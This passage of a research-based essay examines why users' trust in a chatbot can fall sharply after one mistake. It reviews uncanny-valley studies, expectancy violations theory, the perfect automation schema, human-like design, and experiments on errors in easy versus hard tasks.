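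Players sent less money to robots in the valley, and the result held for faces the researchers had composed digitally to differ mainly in how mechanical they looked. But the dip was smaller for money than for liking, according to Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over “Uncanny Valley”*, and the researchers conclude in their highlights only that the valley "may subtly alter" trusting behaviour. Atlas of Science reports that investments depended on the emotion the robot displayed, while Alipour and colleagues report that the valley affected trust whatever the emotion. Both could be right if a friendly expression attracts more money at every level of human likeness without removing the dip.

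Players who send money risk a loss, at least of the bonus, so the game measures something close to trust. But each player was guessing from a photograph whether a stranger would share, while a chatbot user has a record of past answers and mostly wants to know whether the next one is correct.

Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, or related outcomes such as perceived competence and willingness to buy. Of these, 41 tested whether the two were connected, and 31 found a connection. Seventeen found a direct effect and 24 found an effect that depended on other factors or worked through them, including 10 that found both. The remaining 10 studies found no connection.

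That count probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The reviewers accepted each study's own interpretation of its results, and 23 of the 53 studies used only one agent or a narrow range of agents, often two, which cannot reveal a valley. Another seven studies never produced the uncanny effect. In 42 of the studies, participants judged agents only indirectly, such as through pictures, videos or transcripts. Seven studies measured behaviour as well as self-reports, but none of those seven measured trust through behaviour during a live encounter.

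The uncanny valley's effect on trust varies so much with the robot's job and the user's age that it is unlikely to be a general law. In a study of 505 people by Jung and colleagues (2021), an almost human robot lost less trust as a tutor than as a hotel clerk. Tu and colleagues (2020) found a dip in trustworthiness among younger and middle-aged adults, but people aged 60 to 87 trusted robots more the more human the robots looked.

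Good advice can also outweigh an eerie appearance. Dai and MacDorman (2021) had 441 people consult a virtual doctor in one of five visual styles. The 3D-animated versions were eerier than the cartoon and the real doctor, but eeriness had no significant effect on how competent the doctor seemed or on whether people intended to follow the advice. A warm bedside manner mattered more. The study was too small to rule out an effect of the doctor's appearance, but Kulms and Kopp (2019), whom Alipour and colleagues also cite, had a similar result. People reported more trust in a more human-like adviser, but their use of its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

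### Chatbots with and without faces

Only two of the 53 studies used chatbots, and another two used agents with a voice but no body. The reviewers ended their search in October 2024, so any later experiments on language models are missing. Two studies from 2019 brought the uncanny valley into research on chatbot conversations: Ciechanowski, Przegalinska and colleagues' *In the shades of the uncanny valley* and *Help! Is My Chatbot Falling into the Uncanny Valley?*. The second starts from the concern that users may feel uneasy if nobody tells them whether they are talking to a person or a program. In that situation, a mistake could matter a great deal because it might reveal that they are talking to a program, which ChatGPT's users already know.

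In studies of conversational systems, the uncanny element is often a face. Song and Shin (2022), in *Uncanny Valley Effects on Chatbot Trust, Purchase Intention, and Adoption Intention*, asked 185 people to buy a laptop with help from a shop's chatbot. Its avatar was either hyperrealistic and animated or a still cartoon, and depicted either a celebrity or an unknown person. Alipour and colleagues also describe an experiment by Weisman and Peña (2021) in which an AI spoke through a talking head with the participant's own face. The talking head made people uneasy, and those who felt more uneasy trusted AI-generated messages less. This is some of the more direct evidence that eeriness can lower trust in what an AI says, but a text-only chatbot has no face to cause it.

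Voice is a closer test for modern assistants, many of which can speak. Kühne and colleagues (2020) found that the most human-sounding speech did not consistently make people uneasy or reduce trust. Alimardani and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a voice that did not match its appearance, which changed how human the agent seemed but did not significantly affect trust. On the perceptual-mismatch account, the agent should have seemed eerie, so this result suggests that even a noticeable oddity in a speaking system need not reduce trust.

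### From a dip to a drop

Mori's essay includes a few cases in which one object falls into the valley over time. A prosthetic hand seems real until someone shakes it and feels how cold and limp it is. A robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka smiled using 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and the smile became creepy at half speed. Mori also draws death as an arrow from the top of the second hill to the bottom of the valley. So his idea allows for a sudden drop, as long as something makes the object seem less human.

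It isn't obvious that a chatbot's mistake does that, since people make mistakes too. Salem and colleagues (2013) found that a robot seemed more human and more likable when it gestured as it spoke, even if the gestures only partly matched its words. In interviews by Lou and colleagues (2023), followers of computer-generated influencers said that small, deliberate flaws made the influencers seem more natural. A chatbot that misremembered a departure time might also seem fairly human. But a human travel agent would be unlikely to suggest the sea crossing, so how human a chatbot seems after a mistake may depend on the kind of mistake.

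To test this, a researcher would need to ask the same users how human and how eerie a chatbot seems before and after a mistake, and check whether those changes explain the change in trust. Among the studies described here, an experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay (2020) comes closest. Participants took a timed maths quiz with hints from a robot that was either always correct or made mistakes and responded to them in different ways. They then rated how much they trusted the robot and how human it seemed. But the experiment was designed to compare robots and their styles of behaviour, rather than to measure how one user's impression changes after a single mistake.

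Even a mistake that made the chatbot seem less human would not necessarily push it into the valley. On Mathur and colleagues' curve, a face that dropped from 93 to −24 in human likeness would go from the most liked to the most disliked, but one that dropped from −24 to −81 would become considerably less disliked. These figures for faces can't be transferred to text, but they show that a loss of humanness can raise or lower how much a face is liked, depending on where it starts. A chatbot that openly presents itself as an AI may not start near the humanlike peak.

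The timing of the uncanny valley effect also fits this case poorly. In Yam, Gong and Xu's *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* (2024), 41 people rated human and robot faces, and seeing a face for a twentieth of a second produced a similar effect to seeing it for three seconds. Uncanniness can therefore arise at first sight, and it may fade after that. Paetzel-Prüsmann and Castellano (2019) had 48 people meet a social robot with a face designed to be unsettling. Their discomfort fell after the robot had introduced itself for two minutes, though it was mild to begin with, and they considered the robot more competent after playing a guessing game with it. The traveller had the opposite experience, receiving forty good answers before anything bothered her.

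People also lose trust in systems that never seemed human, such as Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting model and the swerving car in the driving simulator. A mistake can reduce trust just by showing that a system is unreliable. Uncanniness is needed only to explain any extra trust that people lose in a human-sounding chatbot when it makes the same mistake as a plain one.

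## Why can a broken expectation weigh more than the mistake itself?

Expectancy violations theory suggests why the same mistake might reduce trust in one system more than in another, even if neither seems eerie. According to the theory, people react both to how good or bad a partner's behaviour is and to how far it differs from what they predicted. The chatbot's advice about seasickness tablets would have been just as wrong on the traveller's first day, but after forty good answers she had more reason to expect something better.

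### From expectation to judgement

Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher, developed the theory in the late 1970s to explain how people react when someone stands unexpectedly close or far away. She later extended it to other behaviour. The theory describes the reaction in four steps.

A person's initial expectation depends on who the partner is, how the two know each other, and the situation. A First Look, the companion site to a communication textbook, defines an expectancy as what someone predicts rather than what they would like. A user may want correct train times and still expect wrong ones.

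Next, the person notices that the message differs from what she expected by more than normal variation, and her attention moves from the message to the partner. The traveller stops thinking about her train and starts wondering what kind of thing she has been consulting. This shift might help explain why her distrust spread from trains to emails, though Burgoon did not design the theory for that question.

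She then has to interpret the behaviour, and people can interpret the same output very differently. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a finding by Rapp and colleagues (2025) about nonsensical answers. People with a computing background or a lot of practice with language models treated them as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting of its own accord, which they found uncanny.

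Finally, she judges the behaviour, partly by how much she values the partner. That value depends on the partner's good and bad qualities and on what it could give or withhold in future. According to First Look's *Expectancy Violations Theory*, a highly valued partner can even become more attractive and credible by doing something unexpected whose meaning is unclear.

A good record therefore raises the traveller's expectations, so a bad answer falls further short of them, but it also gives her reasons to value the chatbot, which should make her more charitable. She might excuse a curt reply, which has several innocent explanations, more easily than the sea crossing to Graz, which has hardly any.

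### Four possible outcomes

Behaviour can be good or bad, and it can match the user's expectation or break it. This gives four combinations:

| | As expected (confirmation) | Unexpected (violation) |
|---|---|---|
| **Good (positive)** | The traveller expects a sensible packing list and gets one. | She expects a clumsy translation of a landlord's message in dialect and gets an excellent one. |
| **Bad (negative)** | She expects a feeble limerick about Graz and gets one. | She expects sound travel advice and gets seasickness tablets for an inland train journey. |

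The theory predicts that the same behaviour affects people's judgement more when it violates their expectations than when it confirms them. Good behaviour should impress people more when they didn't expect it, and unexpected bad behaviour should put them off more.

A large fall in trust after a disappointment is not enough to confirm expectancy violations theory. Suppose two users rate a chatbot's reliability out of 10, one at 9 and the other at 5, and both then get an answer that deserves a 1. If each moves her rating halfway to 1, they end up at 5 and 3. The first user has lost twice as much trust as the second but still trusts the chatbot more. The theory makes the stronger prediction that she will end up trusting it less than the second user does, because the answer shocked her but not the second user. To test this, researchers need to keep the system's behaviour the same, vary what people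 expect, and compare how much they trust the system afterwards.

### Tests with agents and chatbots

*Application of Expectancy Violations Theory to Communication* (Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory with embodied agents, which are computer characters that communicate through a face, body or voice. Participants made decisions with an agent or a human partner. Agents that were unexpectedly good scored higher on task attractiveness (how appealing they were to work with) than any other partner, human or artificial. When people evaluated an interaction positively, they also felt better understood and were more inclined to see the agent as dependable.

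The other half of the prediction failed. Agents that were unexpectedly bad did not produce worse outcomes than agents that were bad as expected. This half matters for a sudden loss of trust because the popular claim is about disappointment. A null result can't prove that surprise made no difference, but it doesn't support the idea that surprise multiplies the damage.

Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021), in *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions*, came closer to the test with two users. They told some of their 175 participants to expect a chatbot and others to expect a human, but everyone talked to a chatbot with either high or low conversational skill. Participants' expectations changed how they evaluated the chatbot, beyond the effect of its actual performance. According to a summary by Bauer College, Grimes's business school, people expected more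 from a partner they believed to be human, violated expectations affected evaluations more than confirmed ones did, and low expectations reduced disappointment.

These results support the theory, but the method introduces another possible cause. People who expect a human and get a clumsy program may resent having been lied to, as well as being disappointed by its answers. ChatGPT's users know they are talking to a program, so they would not have that resentment.

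More recent findings also differ on which kind of surprise matters. In *I am not your typical chatbot*, Hong, Fischer and colleagues (2024) had 204 people talk to an AI chatbot that improvised. People who correctly expected it to do badly were more satisfied than those whose expectations it violated. But people did not enjoy a chatbot that exceeded their expectations significantly more than one that performed as expected. This is nearly the reverse of the result with embodied agents, where good surprises helped and bad ones did no extra harm. An early test with human partners by Burgoon and Hale (1988) also found no clear reward for a good surprise. According to FIU's *Nonverbal Behaviors Social Rewards*, people whose body language was warmer than expected neither gained nor lost much in others' ratings.

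The experiments moderately support the idea that prior expectations affect how people judge a chatbot. There is weaker support for the idea that people penalise a failure more because it is unexpected. The experiments also show that performance itself matters. Grimes and colleagues' participants evaluated the more skilful chatbot more favourably. In *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*, an experiment on emotional support, researchers labelled a chatbot as an expert or a non-expert and had it give either generic feedback or feedback that responded to what the user had written. Responsive feedback improved people's evaluations.

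Users may also lack a definite expectation to violate. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) found that most participants understood AI search tools too abstractly to make sense of individual results. Some pictured the source of the answers as both an unstructured mass of text and a structured database. Features that showed how the tool worked made violations of expectations more stable but left people less satisfied with it. The traveller had probably never predicted anything about chatbots and Austrian geography, and she may have discovered what she expected only when the chatbot failed to provide it.

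### Works perfectly or not at all

The perfect automation schema is the belief that machines work perfectly or not at all. The idea helped explain experiments in which students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, yet neglected the automated aids more often. People who expect machines to be perfect may prefer a machine in principle but stop using it as soon as it makes a mistake.

Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, divided this belief into two parts and wrote a questionnaire to measure each. The first is high expectations. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, give a sample statement: "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The second is all-or-none thinking, as in "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."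 In two studies, people completed the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids, and reported their trust. Scores on the two parts were only weakly related, so many people held one belief without the other. People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking tended to lose more trust after errors, but high expectations were not linked to larger losses.

In this result, the loss of trust depended on what people took an error to mean, which fits poorly with the simple idea that people who expect the most lose the most trust. If a pocket calculator gives 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, it makes sense to throw it away, because the fault probably affects other sums too. A user who reasons about a chatbot in the same way will see the sea crossing as proof that the whole chatbot is broken, while another user with equally high expectations might conclude only that it is bad at maps.

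All-or-none thinking may predict falls in trust partly because the questionnaire used to measure it comes close to measuring loss of trust itself. Someone who agrees that a machine is broken after one error has almost said that they would stop trusting it. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues also note that the questionnaire's items were not very consistent with one another. They wrote a more consistent version, but it was no better than the original at predicting how trustworthy people found a system or whether they intended to rely on it.

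But *Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of robots that assessed threats, found that all-or-none thinking was among the most robust predictors of lower trust. High expectations seem to relate more to how much people trust a working system. In a survey of F-16 pilots about a system that prevents collisions with the ground, pilots with higher expectations of automation trusted the system more, but all-or-none thinking made no clear difference.

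The schema could predict the reactions of people who hold it even if most people don't. If it were common, people should forgive machines less than they forgive humans. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested this in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told participants that their advice came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice, then had the adviser perform perfectly, make errors, and perform perfectly again. People trusted the human expert more than the AI, and the AI more than the novice. Trust fell after the errors and then recovered, and participants forgave all three advisers to about the same extent.

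*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* found the same thing in 2022 with loan assessments and X-rays. Failures lowered trust, but forgiveness did not depend on the type of adviser. In the X-ray task, participants estimated the adviser's reliability at 77% on average, when it was actually 90% for some and 100% for the rest. People with blind faith in machines would have overestimated it. These results are hard to reconcile with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people gave up on a forecasting model more readily than on a human. They also count against the assumption, which Lucas and colleagues share, that people generally start out believing machines are perfect. The schema seems more useful for explaining why some users react much more strongly than others.

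### Does a human-like chatbot get more forgiveness?

Companies often give chatbots names, faces and a friendly manner. Researchers disagree about what this does to users when something goes wrong.

One side argues that human-like design deepens disappointment by raising expectations. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments and an analysis of data from an international telecommunications company. When customers were already angry as they contacted a chatbot, a more human-like design made them less satisfied, less favourable towards the company and less willing to buy from it. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way. The paper attributes the effect to people expecting a human-like chatbot to be more effective than it turned out to be. *Off the Mark* (Mueller, Kuester and von Janda, 2022) cites a related finding by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021)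 that people blame an algorithm more harshly for an error if it seems human.

Others argue that people are more forgiving of something human-like. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. As the advice gradually became less reliable, trust in the more human-like advisers fell less, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. The effect was larger when participants faced more uncertainty. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, most of the differences between them disappeared.

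The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Crolic and colleagues | de Visser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Getting customer service | Taking advice |
| What went wrong | The chatbot was less effective than people had expected | The advice gradually became less reliable |
| Main measures | Satisfaction, opinion of the company, willingness to buy | Trust in the adviser |
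| Effect of human-like design | Harmful, but only for angry customers | Slower loss of trust |

So they don't directly contradict each other. An angry customer may think badly of a phone company and still believe the chatbot's next answer about roaming charges. The type of failure could matter even more. When advice worsens gradually, no answer differs much from the one before it, so participants may never get a sharp shock. People who keep trusting an adviser through a slow decline might not do so after a sudden mistake like the sea crossing.

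Both effects could also occur in the same person. A human-like manner may lead people to expect a more capable partner but not a flawless one, since they know that humans make mistakes. Which effect dominates would then depend on whether the chatbot fails at the whole job or gets a detail wrong. Under Burgoon's theory, mood could also matter. People should be more charitable towards a partner they value, especially when its behaviour is ambiguous, which would fit the greater resilience under uncertainty. An angry customer probably doesn't value the company's chatbot much to begin with. This would plausibly reconcile the results, but neither set of experiments tested it. A direct test would give calm and angry users the same sudden slip from a plain chatbot and a human-like one, and measure trust before and after.

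The task may matter too. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, combined three experiments on 624 people with an analysis of 5,394 prompts to ChatGPT. People wanted more warmth and empathy from a chatbot for tasks that seem to need a person, and less for tasks that seem suited to a computer. ChatGPT adjusted its style to the task, but its adjustments systematically failed to match these preferences. The more human tasks also made ChatGPT seem to have more of a mind, but reduced people's trust in it. Seeming human therefore does not reliably make people trust a chatbot more, even before it makes a mistake.

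### Offensive answers and refusals

A chatbot can break an expectation without getting any fact wrong. Mueller and colleagues distinguish technical errors, where a system fails to carry out a task or produce the intended result, from social errors, where the output may be correct by the system's own criteria but violates a social norm. In a 2017 case they mention, Uber's pricing algorithm detected rising demand for cars and raised fares. The demand came from people fleeing terrorist attacks. The algorithm had detected the demand correctly, but many people were outraged.

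In one of their experiments, 339 people in the United States imagined asking a voice assistant to tell a joke in front of family and friends. They read one of five outcomes and rated the assistant, with higher numbers being more favourable:

| What the assistant did | Competence | Liking | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told a harmless joke | 5.33 | 5.32 | – |
| Told an offensive joke about blondes | 5.10 | 5.10 | 4.62 |
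| Asked three times for the request to be repeated, then gave up | 4.24 | 4.78 | 3.35 |
| Did not respond | 4.16 | 4.38 | 3.52 |
| Told a racist joke | 4.03 | 3.46 | 2.35 |

People considered the assistant that told the racist joke about as competent as the one that did not respond, but they liked it much less and were much less willing to use it again. Perceived competence cannot explain that difference. Mueller and colleagues measured both trust in the assistant's competence and affective trust, a belief that the assistant is caring and sensitive. Both kinds of trust seemed to help explain the effects of the errors, but participants rated everything in one sitting, so it is hard to tell which judgements caused which.

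People liked the assistant only slightly less after the joke about blondes than after the harmless one, and the difference could be due to chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people expect little social sensitivity from a machine, so a minor lapse doesn't surprise them. In Burgoon's terms, the lapse would be a negative confirmation. Mueller and colleagues also link the result to the pratfall effect, in which a capable person becomes *more* likeable after a small blunder. But liking didn't rise in this experiment, so it shows at most that people tolerated the lapse.

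Even the tolerance may have a simpler explanation. The assistant that made fun of blondes still told the joke its user had asked for, while both technical failures left a waiting family with nothing. The comparison doesn't separate the type of error from whether the assistant did its job. People may also forgive an embarrassment they only imagine more easily than a real one.

In Burgoon's theory, "expectation" covers predictions about what a partner will do and also norms about what it *should* do. A user who had read about offensive chatbots might have predicted the racist joke and still found it unacceptable. Low expectations make users less likely to be disappointed, but they do less to excuse behaviour that people think is wrong.

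Refusals can also break expectations without any false statement. Ammari and colleagues collected 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates who used ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024, and sorted the patterns into Burgoon's four combinations. When ChatGPT declined a task before attempting it, students' engagement fell at least as much as after an outright error. Students who had to keep rewording and clarifying their requests were more likely to stop using it. Students tended to use ChatGPT more in the week after it apologized, perhaps because a mistake handled well is a pleasant surprise. These are correlations from a small sample, and they concern reliance rather than trust, but they suggest that counting factual errors would miss some of the reasons people stop using a chatbot.

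### When a familiar chatbot changes

Companies can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or interface. A user who has learned exactly how the chatbot behaves may then find that her expectations are suddenly wrong. Operators of older automation call a similar experience automation surprise. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes it as the startled reaction to a system, such as an autopilot, doing something at odds with the operator's mental model of it. This can happen even when the system has not malfunctioned.

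Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, looked for such reactions in 22,411 Reddit comments from around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5. Some users wrote about ChatGPT as they might about a friend who had changed, with remarks such as "she's lost her creativity". The average sentiment of comments fell slightly, from 0.479 before the release to 0.435 afterwards on a scale from −1 to 1, but remained clearly positive. Only 2.2% of comments mentioned a broken expectation outright, with phrases such as "used to work better". Words suggesting betrayal appeared in 1.2% of comments and words suggesting trust in 13.9%.

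These figures need a good deal of caution. Shang and Liu used AI models as their main research agents, and some of their results are inconsistent. For example, they report eleven types of user but give ten as the best number of groups. They also tested the models directly and recorded GPT-5's replies as extremely short and completely lacking in warmth, which looks more like a failed test than a cold personality. The word counts are crude, since even "I don't trust it any more" contains a word about trust. Only 937 of the comments predate the release, and they may come from different people than the later ones. The data show that some users felt a loss when the model changed, but not how many lost trust or whether anyone's trust fell suddenly.

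A change of model also affects how much trust a user *should* lose. The traveller's forty good answers are strong evidence about the chatbot only if the same system, or a very similar one, produced them all. If the company had replaced the model the night before she asked about Graz, she would have seen only one answer from the new model, a wrong one. The earlier answers would still be some evidence about the company's products, but much weaker evidence about the next answer. If she knew about the change, a sharp fall in trust would be easier to justify than the tally of 40 out of 41 suggests.

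## Do mistakes on easy tasks cost more trust than mistakes on hard ones?

How much the traveller should conclude from one wrong answer also depends on how hard the question was. Anyone with a map could have avoided the mistake about the sea crossing. She might not have minded if the chatbot had missed an obscure exception in the visa rules, because most people would have missed it too. Experiments suggest that people lower their expectations of an AI more when it fails at an easy task than at a hard one. The effect is sometimes small, though, and it did not clearly appear in an experiment where people had to pay to use the AI.

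### Why AI fails at easy things

How easy a task is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for a machine, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. A more recent term, the "jagged frontier", describes how an AI can be far ahead of people on some tasks and behind them on others. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) gives the example of ChatGPT passing a business-school course at Wharton but miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Language models process text in chunks that are usually longer than one letter, so they have less direct access to the letters in a word than people do. Models also tend to do better on tasks that resemble their training data, and a task can be simple for people but rare in that data.

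Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, uses a numerical measure of text similarity to match a parent's question to the closest one in a prepared list, then displays the stored answer. This can lead to strange mistakes, as when one parent asked which car seat to buy and got advice on baby food brands. A human adviser would not confuse the two, but both questions ask for the best brand of something for a baby, and that overlap may count heavily in a similarity score.

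### What an easy failure implies

Dreyfuss and Raux explain people's reactions to such failures as "human projection". People assume that what is easy or hard for humans is easy or hard for AI, and they judge the AI as they would a student taking a test.

The first part of their model describes how people judge a student. Each student, or "agent", has a single level of ability, and each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Strong and weak agents also differ most, in relative terms, in how often they fail easy tasks and how often they pass hard ones. (The paper's printed condition for failures has the inequality the wrong way round, but its predictions require the version given here.)

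Suppose a strong chatbot passes easy tasks 98% of the time and hard ones 70% of the time, while a weak chatbot passes them 80% and 20% of the time. A user is 80% sure that her chatbot is strong. Out of 1,000 chatbots in her situation, 800 would be strong and 200 weak. If each attempts one easy task, 16 strong ones and 40 weak ones fail, so a chatbot that has failed has only a 29% chance of being strong (16 out of 56). If each attempts one hard task instead, 240 strong ones and 160 weak ones fail, so a chatbot that has failed still has a 60% chance of being strong.

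| What the user sees | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Belief that it is strong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 2% | 20% | 29% |
| Fails a hard task | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Passes an easy task | 98% | 80% | 83% |
| Passes a hard task | 70% | 20% | 93% |

The user follows the rules of probability throughout, and one failure on an easy task still lowers her belief by 51 percentage points. A large loss of trust after a single mistake can therefore be rational. A success on an easy task barely changes her belief, because weak agents usually manage easy tasks too.

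She also loses trust in the chatbot on tasks she hasn't seen it try. Before any failure, she expects it to pass 60% of hard tasks. After an easy failure she expects 34%, and after a hard one 50%. An easy failure lowers what she expects on easy tasks much less, from 94% to 85%. If the traveller thinks visa rules are harder than geography, the mistake about the sea crossing should make her doubt the visa advice most.

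Distrust spreads from one task to another when users assume that an AI has a single general ability. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. In controlled simulations, users seemed to form one overall picture of an AI and apply it across tasks. But an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2024), described by Dreyfuss and Raux, found that people generalised only between some subjects, such as from maths to physics but not from maths to literature. So a mistake about geography might damage trust in the timetables a chatbot gives more than in the emails it writes.

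### When the inference misleads

The second part of the model is the projection itself. Users know roughly how hard a task is for people but have only vague hints about how hard it is for AI, so they mix the two:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for AI

Here *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. If a task's difficulty is 10 for people and 50 for AI, someone with a *λ* of 0.5 will treat it as 30. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by assuming that a user starts with human difficulty as a first guess and adjusts it using whatever hints she has. The less reliable her hints, the larger *λ* is, which implies that people who know little about AI should project more.

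Projection does no harm if AI finds the same tasks hard as people do. Suppose instead that a chatbot is equally likely to pass the tasks people find easy and the ones they find hard. If half of the tasks are easy, averaging the earlier figures gives a pass rate of 84% for a strong chatbot and 50% for a weak one. Any failure should then lower the user's belief that the chatbot is strong from 80% to 56%. If she projects fully, her belief falls to 29% after an easy failure, far too low, and to 60% after a hard one, slightly too high.

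To see whether real AI works like this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, and its accuracy was almost unrelated to how hard they were for humans. It failed about a fifth of the problems that nearly everyone could solve and about a fifth of those that most people couldn't.

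Other models fit the pattern less neatly. On the same problems, Google's Bard did worse on those that people found harder. Its results imply that its success rate fell by roughly 20 percentage points between a typical easy problem and a typical hard one. A user who projected human difficulty onto Bard would therefore have been partly right. GPT-4 solved nearly all of the easy problems and did only slightly worse as difficulty rose. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, since it may be sensible for someone with little other information.

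### Predicting ChatGPT's mistakes

In a study run in December 2023, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, with small payments for accuracy. On average, they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones. How hard the problems were for humans affected these estimates about half as strongly as it affected another group's estimates of how other people had done.

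Participants next estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and estimated again. The problem they saw came from either the easiest or the hardest tenth. The regression results imply that estimates fell by about 5 percentage points more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. For human test-takers, the gap was about 11 points. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded. Solving a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

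So projection affects how people react to mistakes, but not by much in this experiment. The invented agents above would produce a gap of 16 points on the same kind of question. The gap here may be smaller partly because participants re-estimated only a hard problem. If people also reason directly from one task to similar ones, a hard failure is more relevant to another hard problem, which would offset some of the effect of ability. An easy failure might lower expectations about other easy problems more, but the experiment did not measure those.

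### A named assistant and a black box

Projection can also make people rely on AI too much. In an experiment in August 2024, participants assigned maths problems to a human or an AI. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to assign easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI. Participants practised on 60 problems, learning after each one whether their choice had succeeded, and then made a final choice between human and AI for each difficulty level.

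Fifty-nine people had an AI assistant called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and displayed its answers as if someone were typing them. The other 58 had a "black box" with no name or human features. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. 55% of the Morgan group chose the best policy, compared with 73% of the black-box group.

Dreyfuss and Raux's model predicts this all-or-nothing choice. Someone who sees the AI beat humans on hard problems concludes that it is more capable, and so expects it to beat them on easy ones too. For the same reason, a user who watched a chatbot solve a difficult visa problem might trust it with a train journey. In the model, someone who no longer sees the AI's answers, like the traveller, can also go on avoiding it indefinitely.

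The black-box description reduced projection, but it also lowered people's expectations of the AI before they had seen it work, from 89% to 75% on easy problems. The difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations, but the samples were small. An earlier, larger sample of 309 people showed the same fall in over-adoption but no increase in best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the first result.

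### Equally useless answers

The experiment closest to the traveller's case used real mistakes by Dewey. Dreyfuss and Raux looked for pairs of conversations in which parents had asked essentially the same question and received useless answers. Other parents then rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way. In one pair, both parents asked which car seat to buy. One got the advice about baby food, and the other was told that the back seat is the safest place to install a car seat. A person could more easily have made the second mistake.

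In the summer of 2024, 905 people in the United States who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive saw three good answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. About half saw the more reasonable answer from each pair of useless answers, and the rest saw the less reasonable one. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more after the less reasonable answers. After the first bad answer, trust differed between the groups by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

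Afterwards, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a library of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others. In *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, Raux (2024) had registered this choice as a main outcome before the experiment, which makes the result more convincing. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second actually used the chatbot, but that was only about 15 people and 6 people.

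The two answers in each pair were not quite equally useless. They had the same median usefulness, but in all five pairs the more reasonable answer had a higher average, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. For instance, a parent who asked about eating chicken salad during pregnancy would get more from advice about salad than from advice about chicken liver. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, and such a small difference probably can't explain the whole effect, though it may have contributed.

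The experiment also tests the effect of how human a mistake looks, which is slightly different from the effect of difficulty. Both parents in a pair had asked an equally easy question. If the chatbot had told the traveller that her train left at 9:58 when it left at 8:58, she would have missed it, and the answer would have been as useless as the seasickness tablets. But people often misread timetables, so these results suggest that she would have lost less trust.

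### Paying to use the tool

A more recent experiment did not find the expected larger drop in what people would pay after mistakes on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or another complication. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

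Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. They earned 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram, so their bids show how much they were willing to pay to rely on it.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.21 |

More errors lowered bids, but gradually. Someone who cared only about average earnings and expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids dropped by 6 cents. The comparison is rough because participants also had to write good instructions and may have disliked the risk of losing money, but it suggests that people who saw few errors were already cautious.

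Every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment cannot show how much the first error lowered bids. Without any errors, bids might have been only slightly higher, or they might have been close to the maximum, which would mean the first error caused a sharp drop. The second possibility matters more for understanding a sudden loss of trust.

Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Difficulty may still matter, because the standard error was about one cent, so the true difference could be two or three cents, about as much as two extra errors lowered bids.

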